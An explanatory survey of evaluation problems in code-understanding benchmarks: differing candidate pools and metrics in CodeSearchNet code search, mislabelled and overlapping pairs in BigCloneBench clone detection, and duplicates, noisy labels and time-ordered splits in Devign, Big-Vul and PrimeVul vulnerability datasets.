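Guo and colleagues also enlarged the candidate pool to all the functions in a language's validation and test data, which they consider closer to real use. The pools range from 4,360 functions for Ruby to 52,660 for PHP. The six pools contain 183,295 functions in total, but only 97,250 validation and test queries remain after filtering, so nearly half of the candidates have no query of their own and act only as distractors. Most of these are probably functions whose queries the filters rejected.

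The scoring method changed too. In the full-pool test, each model turns the query and the function into separate vectors and scores the pair by their inner product. Dong, Leng and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Search with Hard Negative Sampling Based on Fine-tuning*, call this design a dual-encoder, and call a model that reads the query and the function together a cross-encoder. They argue that the cross-encoder is more precise because it can relate single words in the query to single tokens in the code. But a cross-encoder has to process every pair of query and candidate. For Python, 14,918 queries and 43,827 candidates make about 654 million pairs, compared with 15 million when each query has 1,000 candidates. A dual-encoder processes each query and each function only once, so it needs fewer than 59,000 passes for the full pool.

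CodeBERT's two published scores, 0.760 and 0.693, therefore reflect different ways of using the model as well as different data and candidate pools. *Exploring Representation-Level Augmentation for Code Search* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2022) notes that it uses "CodeBERT" to mean the two-vector version that Feng's team describes in an appendix.

### GraphCodeBERT's scores under both tests

Guo and colleagues reported results for both tests. The table gives GraphCodeBERT's MRR.

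| Language | Functions in full pool | 1,000 candidates | Full pool, filtered queries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 4,360 | 0.732 | 0.703 | −0.029 |
| JavaScript | 13,981 | 0.711 | 0.644 | −0.067 |
| Go | 28,120 | 0.841 | 0.897 | +0.056 |
| Java | 40,347 | 0.757 | 0.691 | −0.066 |
| Python | 43,827 | 0.879 | 0.692 | −0.187 |
| PHP | 52,660 | 0.725 | 0.649 | −0.076 |
| Average | | 0.774 | 0.713 | −0.061 |

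Adding candidates cannot raise a model's score, so the gain on Go must have another cause, most likely the query filtering. No model can find the right function from a query that is just a link, so such queries score close to zero, and removing them raises the average.

Suppose that 20 of 100 queries are unanswerable and score 0, while the other 80 average 0.95, so the overall score is 0.76. If a team removes the unanswerable queries and enlarges the candidate pool, which lowers the average on the remaining queries to 0.88, the overall score still rises by 0.12. With only 5 unanswerable queries, the original score would have been about 0.90, and the same changes would have lowered it to 0.88.

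The Python result fits this account, since Python kept the most queries relative to its pool (66 percent) and lost the most points. Java fits less well, since it kept the fewest (40 percent) and its score still fell. The models in the new test also trained on the filtered data, which may have helped more in some languages than in others. Guo and colleagues did not change the filters, the pool and the scoring method one at a time, so their results cannot show how much each one affected the scores.

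Their average scores for all eight models show what happened to the ranking:

| Model | 1,000 candidates | Full pool, filtered queries |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.774 | 0.713 |
| CodeBERT | 0.760 | 0.693 |
| RoBERTa, pre-trained on code | 0.726 | 0.643 |
| RoBERTa | 0.697 | 0.617 |
| Self-attention | 0.563 | 0.419 |
| Bag of words | 0.518 | 0.189 |
| Convolutional network | 0.475 | 0.324 |
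| Recurrent network | 0.258 | 0.338 |

The four pre-trained models keep their order, and the gaps between them stay similar. The bottom three all change places. The pool is probably not the only reason, because the recurrent network's score went up. In the 1,000-candidate column, all seven older models' scores match those in Feng's paper to three decimals, so Guo's team seems to have copied them. For the full pool, the team rebuilt the four simplest models, and its versions may have trained better or worse than the originals.

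The bag-of-words model's drop also casts doubt on the idea that a larger pool makes the test more realistic. It was the best baseline on Husain's 99 real queries, for which models searched the whole corpus of about six million functions. Husain and colleagues attributed this to its strength at matching keywords. The same kind of model came last when the pool was of realistic size but the queries were documentation.

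### How much a larger pool should lower a score

A simple model gives an idea of the effect of pool size. Suppose that each wrong candidate has the same probability p of outranking the right one, independently of the others. If K wrong candidates come out ahead, the right function is in position K + 1 and the reciprocal rank is 1/(K + 1). Averaging over all possible values of K for a pool of N candidates gives:

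expected reciprocal rank = (1 − (1 − p)^N) / (N · p)

With two candidates, the right function ranks first with probability 1 − p and scores 1, or second with probability p and scores 1/2. The average score is 1 − p/2, which matches the formula.

With p = 0.001, the expected score is 0.63 for 1,000 candidates, 0.23 for the 4,360 in the Ruby pool and 0.02 for the 43,827 in the Python pool. Measured scores fall much less as the pool grows. GraphCodeBERT's 0.732 on Ruby with 1,000 candidates corresponds to a p of about 0.00066, from which the formula predicts 0.33 in the full pool, but the measured score was 0.703. For Python, the formula predicts 0.09, but the measured score was 0.692.

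The filters may account for some of that difference, but the main reason is probably that the formula assumes all queries are equally hard, and they are not. Suppose a wrong candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of ranking above the right function for 70 percent of queries, and a one-in-a-hundred chance for the other 30 percent. The average p is now 0.003, three times as high as before, yet the MRR is 0.73 with 1,000 candidates and still 0.69 with 43,827. The easy queries supply nearly all of the score, and the right function stays in first place for almost all of them. The hard queries average only 0.1 even with 1,000 candidates, so their decline barely lowers the MRR.

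If every query were equally hard for a model that also scored 0.73 with 1,000 candidates, its score would fall to 0.03 in the larger pool. Two models with the same score in the original test can therefore score very differently in the full pool, so no fixed factor converts one score into the other.

*Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's cpt-code models, gives a cleaner test of pool size than Guo's results. It evaluates the models with 1,000 and with 10,000 candidates, and their scores are lower with 10,000.

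Part of any such drop may come from MRR, which accepts only one right answer per query. Dong and colleagues point out that other functions in a large collection may be relevant too. If the query is "close the connection", a pool of 40,000 functions probably contains several that do this, and a model's score falls if it ranks any of them above the expected one.

### The version with hidden names

*CodeXGLUE* made a harder test, AdvTest, from the Python part of CodeSearchNet by replacing function and variable names with uninformative ones, so a model can no longer match the word "parse" in a query to a function called `parse_date`. AdvTest has 19,210 test queries, and for each one the model searches all 19,210 functions paired with those queries.

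*CodeT5+* (2023), which introduced the code models of the same name, reports MRR (multiplied by 100) on both AdvTest and the filtered, full-pool Python test. The table shows seven of its nine models.

| Model | Python, full pool | AdvTest |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 67.2 | 27.2 |
| PLBART | 66.3 | 34.7 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 69.2 | 35.2 |
| SYNCOBERT | 72.4 | 38.3 |
| CodeT5 | 69.8 | 39.3 |
| UniXcoder | 72.0 | 41.3 |
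| CodeT5+ 770M | 75.8 | 44.7 |

Every model loses at least 30 points. The number of candidates cannot be the cause, since this pool is less than half the size of the Python one. But the two tests also use different selections of queries.

Moving from the ordinary test to AdvTest hurts CodeBERT most. It beats PLBART by 0.9 points on the ordinary test but trails it by 7.5 on AdvTest, and GraphCodeBERT's lead over it grows from 2 points to 8. GraphCodeBERT also takes as input a graph of where each variable's value comes from. Renaming the variables doesn't change that graph, which may explain part of GraphCodeBERT's advantage. SYNCOBERT scores higher than both CodeT5 and UniXcoder on the ordinary test but lower than both on AdvTest.

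### A leaderboard that mixes the two tests

HyperAI's *Code Search On Codesearchnet*, a leaderboard page, lists six results but not the test each one comes from. GraphCodeBERT has an overall score of 77.4 and CodeT5+ 220M, the smaller of the two CodeT5+ models listed, has 77.1, so GraphCodeBERT appears slightly better than a model released almost three years later.

The original papers show that the two scores come from different tests. Sorted by test, the six overall scores look like this, with Guo's full-pool results added for the two models that have both:

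| Model | 1,000 candidates | Full pool, filtered queries |
|---|---|---|
| cpt-code M | 93.5 | |
| cpt-code S | 93.4 | |
| GraphCodeBERT | 77.4 | 71.3 |
| CodeBERT | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| CodeT5+ 770M | | 77.4 |
| CodeT5+ 220M | | 77.1 |

In the full-pool test, CodeT5+ 220M scores 5.8 points higher than GraphCodeBERT, and the larger CodeT5+ scores 6.1 points higher. On the leaderboard, the larger CodeT5+ and GraphCodeBERT both score 77.4.

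A paper's CodeBERT score is a quick way to tell which test it used. A score of about 76 suggests 1,000 candidates, and a score of about 69 suggests Guo's version. *CodeT5+* reports the same CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT scores as Guo's paper does for the full pool, in all six languages.

No test in these papers includes both the cpt-code models and CodeT5+, so it remains open which is better. The larger cpt-code model leads GraphCodeBERT by 16 points with 1,000 candidates, which suggests that it would also beat CodeT5+, but a lead in one test doesn't show how large the lead would be in the other. OpenAI also trained its models on pairs of text and code from open-source projects, which may include some of the test functions. The CodeT5+ team checked repository names and removed the projects that overlap with CodeSearchNet from its additional training data. In the original test, the cpt-code models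 score 99.8 and 99.9 on Python, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement.

The leaderboard has a second error. In the CodeBERT row, scores are in the wrong language columns. The table compares that row's scores with those in Feng's paper and includes the leaderboard's GraphCodeBERT scores, which are in the correct columns.

| Language | CodeBERT, Feng's paper | CodeBERT, leaderboard | GraphCodeBERT, leaderboard |
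|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 69.3 | 70.6 | 73.2 |
| JavaScript | 70.6 | 74.8 | 71.1 |
| Go | 84.0 | 69.3 | 84.1 |
| Python | 86.9 | 84.0 | 87.9 |
| Java | 74.8 | 86.8 | 75.7 |
| PHP | 70.6 | 70.6 | 72.5 |

The leaderboard lists CodeBERT's scores under the wrong languages, except for PHP. For example, it gives the Python score as the Java score and the Java score as the JavaScript score. The earlier cpt-code paper prints the same numbers under the same wrong headings. Feng's table lists the languages in the order Ruby, JavaScript, Go, Python, Java, PHP, while the cpt-code table lists them as Go, Ruby, Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, so somebody apparently copied the row without rearranging it.

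The average is still right because it does not depend on the order. With the scores in the right columns, GraphCodeBERT is ahead of CodeBERT in all six languages, though by only 0.1 on Go. The leaderboard instead shows CodeBERT ahead by 11 points on Java and nearly 4 on JavaScript.

### Which test later papers use

Many later teams adopted Guo's version. Li and colleagues (2022) cite Guo's filters and search the same fixed pools, and Dong and colleagues (2023) list the same training sets and pool sizes. However, Dong's table reverses the numbers of validation and test queries for Ruby and JavaScript. For Ruby, Guo and Li list 1,400 validation and 1,261 test queries, while Dong lists 1,261 and 1,400. This may be a mistake in the table. If it is not, Dong's team tested its models in those languages on the queries that the others used for validation.

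*Securing Code Understanding* still used the filtered data in 2026, as its Python counts show, but such counts do not establish how many candidates a model has to search.

Kang Yang and colleagues still ranked functions among 1,000 candidates in their 2025 work on rewriting CodeSearchNet's comments, which the section on summarization discusses. They used code search to judge the quality of comments, reasoning that a good comment should make its function easier to find. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, divided the test examples into batches of 1,000 and had the model pick out each comment's function from its batch. The examples came from the cleaned TL-CodeSum data, not from CodeSearchNet.

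The small pool does little harm to their comparison, because they test comments by different writers under identical conditions. But their MRR values are not comparable with the Java column of Guo's full-pool results, even though both measure how well CodeBERT finds Java methods from their comments. The two sets of methods come from different datasets, and Guo's pool has about 40 times as many candidates.

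## BigCloneBench: test pairs that repeat the training functions

Each test example in clone detection is a pair of functions, whereas each test query in code search belongs to one function. One function can appear in hundreds of pairs, so the data is harder to split fairly, and a test set can have far more pairs than distinct functions.

Researchers sort clones into four types. Type 1 clones differ only in spacing and comments, while Type 2 clones can also differ in names and literal values. Type 3 clones have added, changed or removed statements. Type 4 clones, also called semantic clones, do the same job with different code, as bubble sort and quicksort do. Older tools find the first three types by matching text or syntax trees, so researchers compare neural models mostly on Type 4.

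### How BigCloneBench labels its pairs

Svajlenko and colleagues released BigCloneBench in 2014 to measure the recall of clone detection tools. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul describe its construction in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025). The makers chose common programming tasks, which they call functionalities, such as copying a file or computing a secure hash. The first version had 10 functionalities and later versions had 43. For each one, they prepared a few example functions and ran keyword searches over 25,000 Java projects. Human judges then decided whether each function in the search results performs the task.

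The pair labels come from a rule, not from the judges. Any two exemplars or accepted functions for the same functionality are clones, and an exemplar and a function rejected for that functionality are non-clones. For "Copy File", the 6 exemplars and 3,084 accepted functions form 3,090 × 3,089 / 2 = 4,772,505 clone pairs. The exemplars and the 34,018 rejected functions form 6 × 34,018 = 204,108 non-clone pairs. All other pairs have no label, including every pair of functions from different functionalities.

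BigCloneBench has far more clone pairs than non-clone pairs. The first version has about 6.2 million clone pairs and 260,000 non-clone pairs. In a later release with 8.6 million clone pairs, a program that calls every pair a clone gets an F1 of 98.4 percent.

The makers also sorted the clone pairs by how much text the two functions share. Pairs that share less than half of their lines or tokens are called Weakly Type-3/Type-4, and they make up 98.2 percent of the clones in the first version. This category is supposed to be the hard test for neural models.

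### Ten functions and 45 pairs

Suppose a dataset has ten functions. A1 to A5 copy a file, and B1 to B5 sort a list. The ten functions form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Of these, 20 are clones (10 among the A functions and 10 among the B functions), and the other 25 are non-clones that pair an A function with a B function.

A team shuffles the 45 pairs and uses 36 for training and 9 for testing. Each function occurs in nine pairs, so it is missing from the training data only if the test set consists of exactly those nine pairs. The chance that this happens to any of the ten functions is about 1 in 89 million. In practice, both functions of every test pair also appear in the training data.

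A model may not need to analyze the code to classify the test pairs. If the training data labels A1 and A2 as clones, and A2 and A3 as clones, then A1 and A3 must be clones. A model that memorizes which group each function belongs to can classify every test pair correctly and still fail on functions from a new group.

Splitting the functions before pairing them keeps training functions out of the test pairs. With eight functions for training and two for testing, there are 28 training pairs and 1 test pair, and the team discards the 16 pairs that mix the two sets. The loss matters less in a large dataset, because even a tenth of 9,000 functions forms about 400,000 pairs.

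But the test function may still be another way of copying a file, and the model was trained on four of those, A1 to A4. Splitting by functionality, with the A functions for training and the B functions for testing, removes this advantage too. All ten test pairs in the toy dataset would then be clones, so a usable test needs non-clone pairs within a functionality, or several functionalities on each side of the split.

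### The subset in CodeXGLUE

*CodeXGLUE* took its version of BigCloneBench from *Detecting Code Clones with Graph Neural Network and Flow-Augmented Abstract Syntax Tree* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020). Following the work on an earlier model, CDLH, Wang and Li's team kept only functions with at least one labelled pair, which left 9,134 functions from the ten original functionalities. They split the data 8:1:1 and balanced the training set so that half of its pairs are clones.

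CodeXGLUE has 901,028 training pairs and 415,416 pairs each for validation and testing. Pairing 912 functions in every possible way gives exactly 415,416 pairs, and 912 is a tenth, rounded down, of the 9,126 functions in the published files. So the team almost certainly divided the functions before pairing them. If so, the test set does not repeat the training functions, as it would under a random split of pairs, though it still repeats their functionalities.

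The size of the test set is still misleading. Its 415,416 pairs come from only 912 functions, each of which appears in 911 pairs, so a model's error on one function can make hundreds of its predictions wrong. For this reason, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul ran no significance tests on pairs in their own experiment. Guo and colleagues report that GraphCodeBERT's lead over the other pre-trained models (0.950 against 0.941 for CodeBERT) is significant at p < 0.01. If their test treated the pairs as independent, it overstated the certainty of that lead.

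The class balance also differs greatly from the original. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul counted 561,521 clone pairs and 1,170,339 non-clone pairs in CodeXGLUE, which is more than four times as many non-clones as in the first version of BigCloneBench. Only 336,090 of the clone pairs are unique. If exactly half of the training pairs are clones, the validation and test sets together have 111,007 clones among 830,832 pairs, or 13.4 percent.

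The extra non-clones probably come from pairing functions across functionalities. A test set with every pair among 912 functions needs a label for each pair, but BigCloneBench does not label them all. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul traced one function that downloads a file from the web and found it in non-clone pairs with functions from all the other original functionalities. Some non-clone labels across functionalities are likely to be wrong. For example, at least 77 functions accepted for "Copy Directory" call a function named `copyFile`, so they could count as clones of "Copy File" functions.

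### Copied baselines and a changed metric

Guo and colleagues list eight models in their clone detection results. The first five rows match the results of Wang and colleagues in every figure:

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deckard | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| RtvNN | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| CDLH | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| ASTNN | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| FA-AST-GMN | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
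| RoBERTa, pre-trained on code | 0.935 | 0.949 | 0.922 |
| CodeBERT | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.934 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.950 | 0.948 | 0.952 |

Copying scores did little harm to the comparison with FA-AST-GMN, Wang's own model. Guo and colleagues used the data that Wang's team had released, and their 416,328 test pairs are all the possible pairs among 913 functions, about a tenth of the 9,134 functions in that data. GraphCodeBERT and FA-AST-GMN are tied at 0.95, so GraphCodeBERT did not improve on the best of the copied scores.

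The CDLH row is less certain and may come from a different split. Wang's team describes settings for CDLH as if they had run it, but the three scores equal those in CDLH's own paper, whose dataset was never released. The team does seem to have rerun ASTNN, because the original ASTNN paper reports a different precision (0.998) and recall (0.884), measured on a balanced sample of 40,000 pairs. Its F1 of 0.938 is close to Wang's 0.93, although the test data and the kinds of error were different.

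Scores can also differ because of copying errors. Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, give GraphCodeBERT an F1 of 95.0 with a recall of 93.4, but 93.4 is CodeBERT's recall. GraphCodeBERT's was 95.2.

CodeBERT has scores of about 94 and 96.5 on this benchmark, and most of the gap probably comes from the metric. According to Hugging Face's *Code Code CloneDetection BigCloneBench*, a copy of the CodeXGLUE instructions, the scoring script switched from macro F1 to binary F1 in September 2021. Binary F1 covers only the clones, while macro F1 averages the F1 for clones with the F1 for non-clones. In a test set with 13.4 percent clones, Guo's precision and recall for CodeBERT imply an F1 of about 99.1 on the non-clones. Averaging that with the 94.1 for clones gives a macro F1 of 96.6, so changing the metric alone moves CodeBERT's score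 by more than the difference between CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT.

### CodeBERT on the wider dataset

In *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT* (2022), Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on the CodeXGLUE data and reached an F1 of 94.40 on the CodeXGLUE test set. They then tested the model on pairs from the larger version of BigCloneBench, which has 43 functionalities. In one test they removed every pair containing a function from the CodeXGLUE training or validation data, and in another they removed every functionality they had found in those data.

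| Test data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE test set | 93.03 | 95.82 | 94.40 |
| Functions not used in training | 98.18 | 52.41 | 68.34 |
| Functionalities not used in training | 97.77 | 32.67 | 48.97 |

F1 falls by 26 points on new functions and 45 on new functionalities. Recall is the safer measure because the share of clones differs so much between the datasets. Clones make up about 97 percent of the larger version, so a precision of 98 percent is close to what guessing would give. If the filtered sets kept roughly that share, a program that always answered "clone" would beat CodeBERT on both sets.

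Sonnekalb and colleagues suspect that related examples in the training and test sets caused the high original score. If CodeXGLUE had already separated the functions, repeated functions cannot explain the drop to 68.34. The more likely cause is that the wider dataset contains many functionalities that the model was not trained on. The separation by functionality was also imperfect, since the team could recover the functionality of only about 60 percent of the CodeXGLUE examples. Some functionalities from training may have remained in the hardest test, which would inflate the model's score.

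### Clones of unseen functionality

To find out which kind of test matches real use, Kitsios and colleagues looked at three published applications of clone detection, including a search for copies of vulnerable code at Microsoft. In all three, a tool has to find clones of functionalities it was not trained on. But the nine leading neural models they reviewed had all been tested on functionalities that also appeared in training.

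They retested three of these models: CodeBERT, which reads code as text; ASTNN, which reads syntax trees; and CodeGrid, which reads code as a two-dimensional layout. In the BigCloneBench sample that ASTNN and CodeGrid had used, 90 percent of the pairs came from three functionalities, so the team drew a new sample with 100 clone pairs and 100 non-clone pairs for each of 23 functionalities.

In the "one held out" design, a model trains on 22 functionalities and is tested on the remaining one, and the results are averaged over all 23 choices. In one of the other two designs, the model trains on BigCloneBench and is tested on SemanticCloneBench, a set of answers from Stack Overflow. The other design does the reverse. The table gives F1, with accuracy in brackets.

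| Model | Seen functionalities, original papers | One held out | BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 (82.3) | 65.7 (49.8) | 63.2 (50.9) |
| ASTNN | 93.8 | 77.3 (70.8) | 65.2 (48.7) | 42.7 (51.0) |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 66.7 (56.0) | 63.8 (51.0) | 49.8 (52.1) |

The average drop is 31 points of F1. The paper gives 48 as the maximum, but ASTNN loses 51 points in the last column. Half of the pairs in these test sets are clones, so a program that always answers "clone" has an accuracy of 50 percent and an F1 of 66.7. None of the three models does better than that when trained on one dataset and tested on another.

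Part of the drop between datasets could come from differences other than functionality, such as how each dataset defines a clone. The held-out design avoids this problem, and CodeBERT's score falls by only 9.5 points in it. The new sample does not explain the drop, because the models scored between 92.5 and 97.8 on it under the original papers' evaluation method. The team trained only CodeBERT's last layer, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

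They also prompted three language models, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with one clone pair and one non-clone pair as examples. F1 was 63 to 70 when the examples came from the same functionality as the pair being tested and 59 to 68 when they did not. The average drop was only 3 points, but the scores were much lower to begin with.

As a remedy, the team tried contrastive learning, which trains a model to give clones similar vectors and non-clones dissimilar ones. It raised F1 by 9 points on average. CodeBERT improved most clearly, with accuracy rising from 49.8 to 84.8 when it was trained on BigCloneBench and tested on SemanticCloneBench. With one functionality held out, only CodeGrid gained significantly. The team gave the language models a clone example and a non-clone example that share a function, which raised F1 by 5 points for Llama and 3 for GPT-4o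 but made no significant difference for Qwen.

ASTNN did slightly worse with contrastive learning in the held-out design. To find out why, the team examined "Copy File" and found 37 labelled clones that the original model had recognized but the contrastive one rejected. In 33 of them, the two functions had different main purposes, so the contrastive model was arguably right to reject them and the labels were wrong.

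### Labels in the hard category

The judges' instructions made such labels likely by allowing them to accept a function even if it performed "additional related or unrelated tasks". One function that uploads a file to a server counts as both "Copy File" and "Connect to FTP Server". The pairing rule makes it a clone of every other function in both groups.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul drew 406 clone pairs from the hard category, covering all 43 functionalities, and each judged them independently. They counted a pair as a clone only if both functions had the same main purpose. After discussing the 42 pairs on which they disagreed, they accepted 27 of the 406 as clones. Weighted by the size of each functionality, an estimated 93.9 percent of the pairs in the category are mislabelled, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 91.5 to 96.2. Counting all 42 disputed pairs as clones lowers the estimate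 to 84.4 percent. The sample excludes pairs with an exemplar function, which are a tiny part of the category.

Some labels are wrong under any definition. Both reviewers found that 219 of the 779 functions in the sample do not perform the named task at all. For example, one function accepted for "Transpose a Matrix" computes distances between points, and another generates a random graph. A single judge had labelled 88 percent of the functions in the dataset.

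These labelling errors also make the low F1 on unseen functionality weaker evidence of poor generalization. CodeBERT rejects two-thirds of the labelled clones in Sonnekalb's hardest test, which may be because it fails to recognize new tasks or because the functions have little in common and the labels are wrong.

A high score is equally hard to interpret. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul cite a 2022 experiment by Yu and colleagues in which a simple linear model that used only identifier names did about as well as ASTNN and FA-AST. When Yu's team replaced the names with generic ones, the F1 of the neural models fell by 16 to 27 percent.

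The two authors reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench and judged that 128 of them make claims that the wrong labels could weaken. One author saw suggestions from GPT-4o and the other did not, and they settled their differences by discussion. They do not claim that all 128 papers are wrong.

### Is it misuse?

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul call it misuse to use the hard category to test whether two functions have the same main purpose without first checking the labels. The makers of BigCloneBench built it to measure recall and did not intend it for semantic clone detection. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul think that, because of this misuse, many results need new tests before anyone can tell which models are better.

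The most serious objection, from Kitsios and colleagues, is that researchers have no generally accepted definition of a clone, and some think the definition should depend on the use. A programmer who wants to move repeated file-copying code into a shared library might count two functions as clones if both copy a file, whatever else they do. Under that definition, many of the 93.9 percent would be correctly labelled. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul accept that such a task is conceivable, but reply that BigCloneBench's own definition of Type 4 requires the same functionality, and that a test of shared parts would need labels checked for that purpose.

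Kitsios and colleagues also repeated their experiments on OpenJudge, a set of C programs where two programs count as clones if they solve the same problem. The three language models scored between 95 and 99 there, compared with at most 70 on BigCloneBench. This gap is consistent with wrong labels in BigCloneBench lowering the scores, though the models may have seen the OpenJudge programs during pre-training. The smaller models still generalized poorly. After training on SemanticCloneBench, their best F1 on OpenJudge was 37.3, even with contrastive learning. Wrong labels in BigCloneBench therefore cannot be the only reason for poor results on unseen tasks.

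The makers of BigCloneBench commented on a draft of Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul's paper. The two researchers also asked for comments from the teams behind seven papers they discuss, including CodeXGLUE and Wang's, but received none. Wang and colleagues had warned in 2020 that ten functionalities were too few to test current models.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul do not extend their criticism to traditional clone detection, and say BigCloneBench has been useful for measuring the recall of traditional tools for more than a decade. They consider Type 1 and Type 2 pairs unproblematic, since the functions in each pair differ only in formatting, names and literals. They did not test the labels of Type 3 pairs, and leave open whether the functions in the moderately similar ones share a main purpose. In the hard category, a traditional tool with a recall near zero may be better than its score suggests,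 because many of the pairs it misses are wrongly labelled as clones. Precision needs a separate check by hand, since most pairs of functions in BigCloneBench have no label.

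## Devign and Big-Vul: duplicates and time order in vulnerability detection

Most vulnerability detectors judge a single function at a time. To train and test them, researchers need thousands of functions with known flaws, which come mostly from the history of open-source projects. When programmers repair a flaw, they save the change as a commit, and the flaw's entry in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities, often links to that commit. Dataset makers label the old version of each function the commit changed as vulnerable. They use the repaired versions, and functions the commit did not change, as safe examples.

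This method takes little work but causes several problems. A function that programmers fix twice enters the dataset twice, nearly unchanged. A commit that repairs one function may also tidy up five others, and all six get the label "vulnerable". A function labeled "safe" may still have a flaw that nobody had reported when the makers collected the data.

### Two datasets built from fixing commits

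The creators of Devign (2019) searched the commits of four C projects for security-related words and spent about 600 hours checking the results by hand. Only the data from two of the projects, QEMU and FFmpeg, is public. It contains 27,318 functions, 45.6 percent of them vulnerable. *CodeXGLUE* divided these functions at random into fixed training, validation and test sets, so a paper's "Devign" score can come from that split or from one its researchers made themselves. Devign, including its CodeXGLUE version, is the most widely used dataset among the 87 highly cited papers that Ristea, McFadden and colleagues reviewed in the 2026 version of *Direction for Detection*.

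Big-Vul (2020) contains 188,636 functions from 348 GitHub projects, and 5.8 percent of the functions are vulnerable. Its makers followed links from CVE entries and labelled as vulnerable every function that a fix had changed, without checking by hand. The LineVul team, whose detector is built on CodeBERT, published a version of Big-Vul with a fixed random split. At least two other papers use the same split, according to Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*.

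### Why the duplicate rates disagree

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, found duplicates among 17 percent of Big-Vul's functions. Ding and colleagues put the figure at 12.7 percent. For Devign, the two results are 10.1 and 0.6 percent. The teams counted different things:

| | Croft and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Functions they checked | All functions in the dataset | Vulnerable functions in the test set |
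| Where the copy had to be | Anywhere in the dataset, with the same label | In the training set, with any label |
| What counted as a copy | Near-duplicates | Exact copies |
| Spacing | Ignored | Removed before comparing |
| Comments | Ignored | Compared as text |
| Big-Vul | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| Devign | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Croft and colleagues used Allamanis's near-duplicate detector, which compares only names and literals. Their count includes pairs of copies within the training set, which do not leak anything into the test set. Ding and colleagues counted only copies that a model could have seen before the test, but they missed copies in which a single comment had changed.

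Differences in spacing alone can hide duplicates. DiverseVul's creators removed duplicates from this newer dataset by comparing hashes, short codes computed from each function's text, but they did not remove the spacing first. Ding and colleagues still found copies of 3.3 percent of the vulnerable test functions in the training set.

Neither rate predicts how much the copies raise a score. Croft and colleagues trained LineVul on four datasets, with five random splits each, and tested it with and without the cross-set duplicates. Two of the datasets are D2A, which takes its labels from a program that searches code for errors, and Juliet, which consists of generated test programs. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

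| Dataset | Functions with a near-duplicate | MCC with cross-set duplicates | MCC without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 17.0% | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Devign | 10.1% | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| Juliet | 83.7% | 0.909 | 0.814 |
| D2A | 97.9% | 0.774 | 0.141 |

Big-Vul has more duplicates than Devign, but removing them did not change LineVul's score. LineVul found 76 percent of the vulnerable functions with and without the duplicates, so its high score on Big-Vul must have another cause.

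### Labels and who checked them

Estimates of label quality also depend on the definition used. According to Croft and colleagues, 80 percent of Devign's "vulnerable" labels are correct, while Ding and colleagues put the share at 24 percent. Ristea and colleagues report that Risse and Böhme found 50 percent. For Big-Vul, the published figures are 54, 39 and 25 percent.

Croft and colleagues checked whether the changed lines were related to the reported flaw, and counted doubtful cases as correct. Ding and colleagues checked whether the function itself was vulnerable, and counted a label as wrong if the flaw spanned several functions. Both teams read small samples, 70 and 50 functions per dataset, but sampling error cannot explain the gap between 80 and 24 percent.

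Wrong labels affect scores as well as training. When Croft and colleagues replaced the labels in their samples with corrected ones, LineVul's precision fell by 29 percent on Devign and by 50 percent on Big-Vul.

### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to fix these problems together. They merged Big-Vul with three similar datasets and left out Devign, because many of its commits had nothing to do with security. They then took the following steps:

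1. They removed spaces, tabs and line breaks from every function and computed a hash of the result.
2. They dropped functions whose hash was the same before and after the commit, and kept one copy of each remaining hash.
3. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the only one that the commit changed, or if the official description of the flaw pointed to it. A description could do so by naming the function, or by naming a file in which the commit changed no other function.
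4. They sorted the functions by commit date and used the oldest 80 percent for training, the next 10 percent for validation and the newest 10 percent for testing. Functions from one commit stayed together.

The resulting dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. In samples the team checked by hand, the two labelling rules were right 86 and 92 percent of the time. Deduplication removed only exact copies, so near-duplicates can remain.

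The team fine-tuned five models on Big-Vul, tested them on both datasets, and then trained the same models on PrimeVul. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Model | Trained and tested on Big-Vul | Trained on Big-Vul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 68.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 19.6 |
| UniXcoder | 65.5 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| CodeT5 | 64.9 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
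| CodeBERT | 62.9 | 4.5 | 20.9 |

The abstract reports that StarCoder2's score falls from 68.26 to 3.09, with the model trained on Big-Vul in both cases. The introduction to *From Generalist to Specialist* (Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2024) quotes both figures without mentioning the training data. When the model is trained on PrimeVul instead, the score falls to 18.05, still a loss of about 50 points.

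StarCoder2 is best on Big-Vul and worst on PrimeVul, and CodeBERT moves from last to second. The PrimeVul ranking is uncertain because it depends on a few dozen functions. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that UniXcoder found about 111 of the 695 vulnerable test functions and StarCoder2 about 85.

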